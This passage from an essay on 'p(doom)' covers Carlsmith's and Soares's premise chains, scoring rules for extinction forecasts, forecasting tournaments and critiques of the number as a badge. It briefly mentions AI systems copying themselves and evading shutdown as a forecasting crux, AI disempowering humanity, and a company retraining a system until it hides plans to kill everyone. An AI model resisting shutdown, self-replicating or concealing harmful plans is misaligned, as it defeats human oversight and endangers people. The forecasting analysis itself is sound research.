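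Soares also proposed checking a chain of steps towards doom against a chain of steps towards survival. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who handle alignment seriously and competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three. For instance, researchers might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. Soares's chain towards survival may therefore leave out other routes to its outcome, as may a sceptic's chain towards doom.

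The exercise is still a better check than the one in Carlsmith's report, which restates the argument in positive terms and gets a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. That version lists several ways to be safe and asks for the probability of at least one. With three premises it amounts to

1 − 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 95%,

which is the original product subtracted from 1. It might catch someone who instinctively gives low probabilities to frightening statements, but it can't reveal a missing route. The forecaster Eli Lifland had a similar complaint. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says the report is framed around avoiding catastrophe, when it could have been framed around reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought this might bias readers towards low estimates.

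### A personal calculation

Private individuals have used the same method. After a public debate with Liron Shapira, one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worked through Shapira's list of eleven claims that contradict the case for doom. Anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. The writer gave 15% to the claim that AGI won't arrive by 2040, 30% to the claim that intelligence brings moral goodness, 50% to the claim that the most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe, and 1% to several others. A flowchart combining these answers gave a 30.63% chance of doom.

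The writer then adjusted this figure using three Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The writer used 0.75 because earlier predictions of humanity's end had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave very low estimates, and 0.6 because AI companies and governments were behaving as if the risk was manageable. Multiplying everything together gave

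0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 2.76%.

This calculation is wrong because a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of a claim, not its probability. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the three factors gives about 0.040 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%. The error is small here, but someone who reached 90% on the flowchart would get 8% by the writer's method and 45% by the correct one. As a commenter noticed, the writer's factors could not produce an answer above 9%, whatever probability the flowchart gave.

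Most of the result therefore comes from the three adjustments, which reduced the flowchart's answer by a factor of eleven. The most important adjustment was for the superforecasters, whose average estimate the writer gave as 0.12%. Another commenter pointed out that the forecasters in the study behind this figure had been chosen for their scepticism about AI risk, so it doesn't show what superforecasters in general think. The adjustments probably also overlap, since superforecasters would already have considered the many failed predictions of doom.

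Before starting, the writer believed the answer was between 1% and 5%, and admitted that ending up in the middle of that range could look like confirmation bias. The post is more useful as a list of the writer's reasons than as an estimate, because a reader who thinks 30% is far too high for the idea that intelligence brings moral goodness can dispute that specific number.

### A tree whose definitions kept changing

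Some people draw a tree instead of a chain, with each claim dividing into several others. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to build one that would give probabilities to the assumptions in arguments for doom. The top statement in its shared version was "Dangerous AI occurs". One branch, about what the AI could do, divided into about a dozen claims on topics such as reasoning ability and optimisation. The other branch, about the external environment, had only two claims: that human policy would be conducive and that the capacity for AI development would last. Both were arguably certain, so there was little point in giving them probabilities.

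One participant tried to add the usual ideas from AI safety to the environment branch of the tree. Each addition raised questions about definitions, because the team hadn't agreed on what counts as a goal, whether an AI that is indifferent to people is misaligned, or which capabilities make a system dangerous. The participant decided that many claims in the usual argument are definitions that people treat as facts about the world, and that giving them probabilities only makes intuitions look like mathematics.

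That is a fair description of some trees. The word "goal" causes the same trouble here as "doom", and no experiment on AI systems would settle what it means. Carlsmith's premise 4 is much better in this respect because it names a sum of money, though people would still have to agree on how much of the damage AI had caused by seeking power. (Trees built from observable events go further in this direction.)

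The participant eventually inverted the tree to start with what makes the world vulnerable to catastrophe, such as threats to human life or to the environment that supports it. The new version treats AI as one of many things that could make those conditions worse. On this view, danger comes from the combination of an AI system and its surroundings. The probability of doom is then the product of three probabilities: that dangerous conditions can change, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that they get worse faster than people can correct them.

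This probably doesn't solve the problem of definitions. The participant had removed the threshold beyond which humanity can't recover, because any threshold would be debatable, and described doom as a course that humanity can't leave. But the formula compares the speed of the damage with the speed of correction, and people who are falling behind this year may catch up later. The formula also multiplies the three probabilities with no indication that the later ones depend on the earlier ones, which is the first mistake on Yudkowsky's list.

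The complaint that the environment is neglected applies much more to the team's first tree than to Carlsmith. His premises 2, 4 and 5 depend heavily on competition between companies, regulation and how people respond to early accidents, but his figures do average over the possible responses.

### What Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about

The total that comes out of these calculations depends on how many steps people list, what they leave out and how well they imagine surprising events. The individual steps are more useful, because they show where two people part ways. Carlsmith and Soares both gave figures for the three-premise version:

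| Premise by 2070, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| The unsafe ones disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| **Total** | **about 5%** | **77%** | **about 17** |

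Their disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive accounts for very little of the gap. If Soares had accepted Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise, his total would still have been 59%. They differ most on what happens once people have built dangerous systems that look attractive to use.

Soares predicted that civilisation would waste any warning it got about AI. He pointed out that COVID-19 had cost about $10 trillion and that governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but thought the reactions to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also instructive. He expected that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the backlash could include research bans and threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be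 enough, but thought it very unlikely that a system could kill 50 million people and not everyone.

The steps don't show exactly where Soares and Carlsmith disagree. Soares used his own idea of a dangerous system, which Carlsmith's definition didn't quite match, and warned that this might move some of the disagreement from one premise to another. He had in mind systems that could, for example, design machines to kill everyone at once, so it is unsurprising that he rated the last premise much higher. Part of the factor of 4.8 may come from their imagining different kinds of AI.

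A shared list of premises also lets other people give their own estimates, which readers can compare with Carlsmith's one premise at a time. Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report by philosophers, computer scientists and AI safety researchers, with a table of their probabilities and main objections. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the premises too, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

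Carlsmith wanted to narrow his disagreement with Soares further, to specific predictions. He suggested asking what the head of an AI company would do after seeing one of the company's systems draw up a plan to kill everybody. Soares expected the company to retrain the system until it stopped showing such plans and then carry on, while Carlsmith expected a much bigger panic.

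## Why the forecast cannot be scored

Carlsmith and Soares could find out which of them was right about the head of an AI company, because both would still be alive to see the panic or the retraining. Forecasters resolve a forecast by observing the outcome, then grade it with a formula called a scoring rule. Nobody would be alive to do either after extinction, so the two couldn't find out who was right about that.

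A common scoring rule is the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. As with calibration, one result reveals little, so people average her scores over many questions.

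The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone thinks a river has a 20% chance of flooding. If she says 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. It would be about 0.20 if she said 1%, and 0.25 if she said 50%.

### The scores nobody can record

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100, and another gives 20%. Their Brier scores would be:

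| Forecast | Humanity survives | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If everyone dies, a 20% forecast scores better than a lower one, but nobody is left to calculate the scores. Scores can be recorded only if humanity survives, and in that case the lower forecast always scores better. Someone who cared only about her recorded score would therefore forecast 0% whatever she believed, so the Brier score is no longer proper for this question.

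Survival to 2100 wouldn't prove a 20% forecast of doom wrong, since that forecast implies an 80% chance of survival. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a 20% forecast and a 1% forecast are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the 74 years to 2100, the reader should multiply the odds in favour of the 20% forecast by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. That lowers the probability that it is right from 50% to about 45%.

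A shorter wait is worth even less. If the yearly risk is constant from 2026 to 2100, ten uneventful years multiply the odds in favour of the 20% forecast by

0.80^(10/74) / 0.99^(10/74) ≈ 0.970 / 0.999 ≈ 0.97.

The reader would move from 50% to about 49.3%. Many people expect the danger to come sooner, which makes the early years more informative. But even if the whole 20% fell within the first decade, surviving it would multiply the odds by only about 0.80. Coxon's 10% covers roughly the ten years to 2036. If humanity survives that period, someone comparing his forecast with one near zero should multiply the odds in favour of his by about 0.9.

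Survival is much stronger evidence against a forecast of nearly certain doom, provided the forecast names a date. If the risk is constant over time, ten years of survival would reduce the odds of a 95% forecast for 2100 against a 1% forecast by a third, and survival to 2100 would reduce them by about 95%. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* therefore exaggerates when it says that no outcome could settle a disagreement between someone at 95% and someone at 50%. If both mean extinction by the same year, survival to that year would favour the 50% forecast by ten to one. The essay's claim is much closer to the truth for the moderate figures that most people in the field give.

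### Why bets don't help

Bets normally give people a reason to be accurate, and market prices can summarise what bettors believe, but neither works for extinction. A ticket that pays £100 if AI kills everyone by 2100 is worthless even to someone who is sure it will, because no one would be alive to pay him or to spend the money.

A ticket that pays £100 if humanity survives to 2100 doesn't solve the problem either, because it pays the same as a safe government bond in every future where anyone can spend money. Optimists and pessimists should therefore both value the ticket at the price of the bond, so its price doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

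The optimist could instead pay the pessimist now, and the pessimist could repay a larger sum in 2100 if they are both still alive. Leaving aside ordinary interest, someone who gives extinction a 20% chance breaks even by promising £125 for every £100 she receives, and someone who gives it a 1% chance breaks even at £101. But over 74 years, the difference between £100 and £125 comes to about 0.3% interest a year. The chance that the pessimist goes bankrupt or dies of other causes before 2100 would probably affect the terms more than her views on AI.

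### Outcomes that leave witnesses

Most of these difficulties are specific to extinction. If AI systems took over but left people alive, those people could notice and, in principle, check who had predicted it. Survivors of a disaster that killed half of humanity could also count the dead, so they could resolve Christiano's forecast of a 20% chance that most humans would die.

A forecast with no deadline can never be shown to be wrong. A prediction that AI will "eventually" take over could still be confirmed if it happened, but an undated prediction of extinction could not, because nobody would be left to confirm it.

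A precise definition doesn't always make a forecast possible to score. In a study of disagreement about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Survivors would have to wait a million years to confirm that a collapse met this definition.

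Forecasts with lower thresholds are easier to score. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about catastrophic harm, which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing such harm. Survivors could check the number of deaths and the financial damage, though they might disagree about how much of the harm AI had caused. The definition also included "civilization-scale intangible harms", such as the collapse of democratic norms, which would be much harder to score.

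### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get careful estimates anyway. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good predictions.

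The institute couldn't reward anyone for being right about 2100, so it rewarded things it could judge sooner. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of good forecasters each predict the other team's median answer and get feedback within days, even on questions about the distant future. The tournament paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also predicted other participants' forecasts accurately.

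Reciprocal scoring can reward teams for sharing the same error. If both teams believe the risk is 1%, each can predict the other's forecast perfectly even if the risk is really 20%. Its inventors wanted people to treat it as a tentative proxy for accuracy, to be trusted only after it has produced accurate forecasts on questions people can check.

The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
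|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of people die within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The median expert and the median superforecaster differed more about AI, in percentage points, than about any other risk. Estimates also varied widely within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest, and most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. Participants answered in percentages, which can greatly inflate the public's estimates of tiny risks.

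Hardly any participants changed their minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that this was true even of the most active ones, who could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if people look for support for their existing beliefs when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. Consistent with this, strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how much risk other people saw.

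That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's opinions is also not a very reliable sign that someone is wrong about AI.

The tournament also made it hard for participants to persuade each other. Those who commented on the announcement remembered slow written exchanges, hasty notes from teammates and a wait of more than a week for feedback. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Another found comment threads inadequate and kept wanting to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended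 an effective altruism meetup, which makes the experts a poor sample of their professions.

### Checking the short-run forecasts

The tournament included 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts had given 8.6%. Those forecasts would receive Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%.

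The two groups' accuracy was nearly identical across all the resolved questions, and both expected much faster progress in green technology than the world achieved. This weakens a pessimist's case for trusting the experts more about extinction. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

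The institute also compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. This is the most direct evidence available on whether a forecasting record can settle the argument about p(doom), and so far it can't. But the test was weak, because it covered only 38 questions, some of them about hydrogen and carbon capture, and the participants were too similar in accuracy for a modest relationship to be easily detected. Many more questions will resolve in 2030.

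### Eight weeks of arguing

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to understand their disagreement. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

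| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group changed its estimates somewhat, but often for reasons that had little to do with the sceptics. Six members lowered theirs, and three of those six attributed this to the attention politicians and the public had begun paying to AI after GPT-4.

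Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. They also mostly agreed that powerful AI would arrive, which they defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. One tournament participant remembered the main disagreement there as whether AI would transform the world this century. This smaller group disagreed more about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

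The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers could change their minds and would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted purely theoretical arguments. Its absence by 2030 would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

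But participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The institute gives an example of how much a fairly good crux might move a concerned participant who starts at 25%. She thinks the event in question has a 20% chance of happening, in which case her estimate would drop to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%. These average out to 25%, as they must:

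0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

She will probably become slightly more worried, but there is a one in five chance that she will become much less worried. Neither result would bring her estimate close to 0.12%.

The groups also cared about different questions. The concerned group wanted to know whether alignment research would succeed, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies or try to seize power in ways that did real harm. Neither group found the near-term economic effects of AI very informative. Both would take it seriously if their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because they would assume those peers had learned something important.

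The two groups agreed much more when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human wellbeing, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Several sceptics regarded even a 1% risk as far too high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. So people whose estimates for 2100 differ more than a hundredfold may support some of the same precautions.

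### The case from outside

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think governments should use any of these figures. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, and reissued it in 2026 because they thought the estimates had become more influential but no more rigorous. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

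One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers, called a reference class. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Proposed reference classes for AI catastrophe include extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

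The adversarial collaboration illustrates their point. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both observations are true, and nobody has a neutral way to decide which reference class AI belongs to. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that this problem affects every interpretation of probability, so calling p(doom) a personal credence doesn't avoid it.

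Another way is to derive the probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, using physics and records of past impacts, because new laws don't change an asteroid's course. Nobody has tested a comparable model of how AI, companies and governments will behave. Carlsmith's six premises are a model in a loose sense, but most of their probabilities come from judgement.

Nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting the end of humanity, and a good record on other questions, such as elections, may not be a reason to trust her judgement on this one. Ordinary scoring also barely tests very low estimates. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% differ by only about 0.0001 on the Brier score, so a forecaster could exaggerate small risks a hundredfold for years with little effect on her average.

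Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is partly about democracy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. Someone whose business depends on freely available AI models could fairly ask why she should give them up because a forecaster put P(doom) at 10%. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to readers of AI as Normal Technology or researchers making such forecasts privately. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on one of its surveys of AI experts.

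Critics within AI safety such as Yudkowsky and Nanda would welcome much of this, since they also distrust quick numbers. But the two sides draw different conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor think the culture around p(doom) reflects a preoccupation with superintelligence that harms safety work more broadly. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence will very probably kill everyone, and that the case for this is strong enough to justify stopping its development even if nobody agrees on a percentage.

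The lack of a reliable number is no reason to favor either of them. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to the essay's claim that restrictive policies were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, what justifies confidence in that claim? The essay's argument about legitimacy might still put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but that is a political view, and somebody who thinks the stakes are high enough could reject it.

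### Decisions without a track record

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials have to estimate the risk somehow. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that policy debates already assume these risks are big enough to matter. He wanted to make those assumptions explicit, though he accepts that both the experts and the superforecasters might be wrong.

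*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defended the use of probabilities for rare and unprecedented events in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman was then working at the forecasting platform Metaculus. A summary attached to the paper adds that probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress well and can complement scenario planning.

An example shows to what extent this reply holds. Suppose a safety rule costs £1 billion and would cut the chance of a £1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost on average if the chance of the disaster without it is above 1%, because a tenth of 1% of £1 trillion is £1 billion. An official who accepts or rejects the rule on those grounds is judging whether the risk is above 1%, even if she never writes down a number. She has to choose between estimates of 0.12% and 20%, though not between 5% and 20%, since both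 of those are above 1%.

The Cosmos Institute answers that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap, reversible measures, and wait for observable milestones before spending more. This is good advice, but someone still has to decide which dangers deserve money and how early the milestones should trigger action.

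Officials have to judge how large the risk is, but that doesn't give any particular person's p(doom) authority. An official who relies on someone's estimate should be able to explain why she believes it, and "a respected researcher said 10%" is a poor explanation.

### Forecasting things people will see

Several projects try to replace the unanswerable question with ones people can check. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on extinction. They used the interviews to write 75 questions with clear rules for resolution. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something such as stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three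 months.

They then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their estimates of extinction. These responses give a question's value of information, which is high if the answer would probably change the estimates a lot. A question about an event that would sharply raise the estimates but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

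The scores are small even with the ninefold difference. The question about elections and movement scored 3.55% of the maximum, which a question would reach only if its answer revealed whether AI would cause extinction. The best question from the websites scored 0.28%. The eight raters were mostly sceptical superforecasters, the process took a great deal of work, and the scores depend on people's predictions of how their own minds will change. The researchers suggest checking after 2030 whether people changed their minds as they had predicted.

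The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the survey that Narayanan advises, asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public about AI in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who usually give lower figures than the experts, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both think that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031. These forecasts could therefore be tested within a few years.

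The panel also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant, and with rapid progress, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
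| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures define the disaster and state a condition, which avoids two of the problems with an ordinary p(doom). But at most one of the conditions can come true, so nobody can score the forecasts made under the other. If progress falls between the two conditions, nobody can score either set of forecasts.

Even when a question is clear, a forecaster can be right about much of what matters and get no credit. The panel put a 50% chance on the United States, Britain or the European Union restricting the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had already released them, so the suspension didn't count, even for a forecaster who had expected governments to intervene.

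Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems as forecasters. Tim Harford described the project in the Financial Times in September 2026, after Hubinger's warning put p(doom) in the news. Tetlock's usual remedy for vague predictions was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death. The project therefore predicts a series of disasters, starting with the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives. Its AI forecasters give less than a 0.5% chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050.

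Little evidence will emerge soon about whether those last two figures are right, but people can check the forecasts of smaller losses to see whether the systems forecast well. AI forecasters can also answer the same questions every week without getting tired, which would have helped the tournament.

The larger problem is how to use data on small disasters to estimate the chance of extinction. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance. But the people who fear extinction are worried about future systems, and a count of deaths caused by today's systems may be almost useless for predicting the harm from those.

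Two people who both accurately predicted an accident may also draw opposite conclusions from it about the risk of extinction. Some members of the expert panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before AI killed a tenth of humanity. If an AI system killed 5,000 people and a strict law followed, someone who agreed with them might become more hopeful, while someone who expected the law to fail might become more worried.

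## The figure as a sign of allegiance and as a public message

Yudkowsky's fifth objection is about why people keep exchanging p(doom)s even though nobody can score them. He thinks the number's real social role is as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" (guesses about when AGI will arrive) at parties, and just as they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom) and traded that instead. He finds p(doom) slightly less absurd than timelines as a marker of personal identity, but doesn't think it helps anyone consider the underlying questions without feeling pressure.

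King calls p(doom) a shibboleth, a word that shows which group its user belongs to. People who fear AI celebrate when somebody powerful uses it, and their opponents respond by calling them "doomers". King thinks this lumps everyone who is worried into one group, which critics can dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument. Harms calls "doomer" a slur and says it misrepresents people like him, who predict doom if humanity carries on but are hopeful if it stops.

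A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* complains that each side also uses the number to decide whom to ignore. People with a high p(doom) often say that anyone whose figure is too low should be disregarded, and vice versa. The commenter compares this to evaporative cooling, in which the fastest molecules escape from a liquid and leave the rest colder. Similarly, a group that loses its dissenters becomes more uniform.

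### How a badge could distort estimates

Suppose eight people put p(doom) at 5%, 15%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 85% and 95%. Their average is 50%. Now suppose the four above 50% and the four below it stop listening to each other. The average is 77.5% in the higher group and 22.5% in the lower one. If everyone then moves halfway towards their own group's average, the person at 60% rises to about 69% and the person at 40% falls to about 31%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to nearly 38, though neither has learned anything about AI. The members of each group also agree more closely than before, and they may mistake that agreement for evidence, much as averaging Ruth, Omar and Lena's answers would count Ruth's evidence three times.

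People might also adjust what they say without changing what they believe. An employee who privately thinks the risk is 2%, but whose colleagues mostly say 30%, may say 10% to avoid an argument. Changing a number can also harm a person's standing. A researcher known for an estimate of 80% who lowers it after an encouraging result may seem to be changing sides.

The critics' evidence that any of this happens is anecdotal. King described his post as speculation. He recalled a Twitter joke that having too low a p(doom) can get you shut out of the effective altruists' "cuddle pile", but he couldn't find it again. Yudkowsky and the commenter were reporting their own impressions. There are also anecdotes on the other side. Kokotajlo, for example, openly lowered his figure from 85% to 70% and explained why. But he was already well known for his views on AI, and a new employee might find it harder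 to do the same.

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk found that both groups would take it seriously if their own peers changed their minds. That could be loyalty or ordinary trust in people whose judgement they knew. A better test would be to ask the members of a research group for their p(doom), with some randomly assigned to answer anonymously and the rest in front of colleagues. If the public answers were closer to the group's usual figure than the anonymous ones, people would probably be adjusting what they say.

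It is also unclear how much of the problem is due to the term itself. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* thinks p(doom) spreads because of anxiety, which can act through tribalism or in other ways. Another points out that the phrase is short enough to fit in a tweet or to shout at a house party. If they are right, anxious people who gave up p(doom) would probably find another short phrase to sort one another by, as they did after timelines.

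### Sorting people by their answers

Shapira regularly asks guests for their P(doom). *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Shapira's autumn 2026 interview with the AI safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, still had a segment called "What's Your P(Doom)?", with a trademark sign. The next segment was partly about keeping one's identity small.

Shapira thinks the question gives him about one bit of useful information, because it identifies the guests, over a third of the total, who don't put the risk between 10% and 90%. One bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no answer when you thought both answers equally likely. If exactly a third of guests fall outside the range, finding out whether a guest is one of them provides, on average,

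−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

So his estimate is about right. If only 5% of the audience fell outside, the same question would provide 0.29 bits. The share may be higher among AI safety researchers, though. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, 8 of the 19 safety researchers he had made a prediction about gave 10% or less to the claim he asked about, though that claim covered only one cause of a bad future.

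Shapira calls P(doom) important because guests' policy arguments often depend on it. He thinks the gap between Tegmark's figure (above 90%) and Ball's (below 0.1%) explains most of their disagreement about policy.

People's estimates of the risk may well shape their policy views, but the two would also match if the estimates were signs of allegiance. Someone who dislikes regulation might say 0.1% because other opponents of regulation say it. An interviewer could check by asking whether the guest would support a ban if the risk were 20%. If she would, her estimate matters to her position. If she wouldn't, perhaps because she distrusts governments with that much power, the debate should turn to whether governments can be trusted with it.

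*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking an AI company's employee for their p(doom) and using the answer to decide whether to explain the danger or discuss what to do about it. This resembles what the critics describe, since the questioner draws a conclusion about a person from a number. The post even suggests that someone below 1% may be "dumb in some ways". But the questioner keeps talking to the employee, whereas the people the commenter complained about use the number as a reason to stop listening.

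Still, the employee who says 80% is treated as a colleague, while the one who says less than 1% is treated as a pupil. If the second employee has studied the arguments and rejected them, he will have to sit through an explanation of things he already knows. The post's remedy is to follow the number with an open question about why the person believes it. The number does little harm if the questioner asks that first and is open to changing her own mind.

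Employees may also learn what the questioner thinks of people who give estimates below 1%, and start saying 5%. The post admits that p(doom) can make people unwilling to hold or share beliefs that differ from those of the people around them, and doesn't think the term is worth spreading. But it says this reluctance would arise without explicit probabilities too. That is plausible, because "I'm not very worried" reveals someone's side about as clearly as "1%" does.

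Sorting people into broader groups might reduce the pressure. *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to get AI paused, and that differences above that level are of limited use. On this view, people at 10% and 90% belong on the same side, and neither has much reason to boast about the number. This assumes that a pause would help. Ines, who thinks a treaty would raise the risk, could put p(doom) at 30% and still oppose one.

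### Whether probabilities persuade

King's complaint about persuasion is separate, since a number that divides researchers could still convince the public, and one that doesn't divide them could fail to. He thinks most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI could kill everyone weird. People who hear the two together can easily reject both, and may be harder to convince of either afterwards. On Twitter, he found that effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, often called the number made up. When people tried to explain probability theory to them, the accelerationists often ended up denying that the theory was valid.

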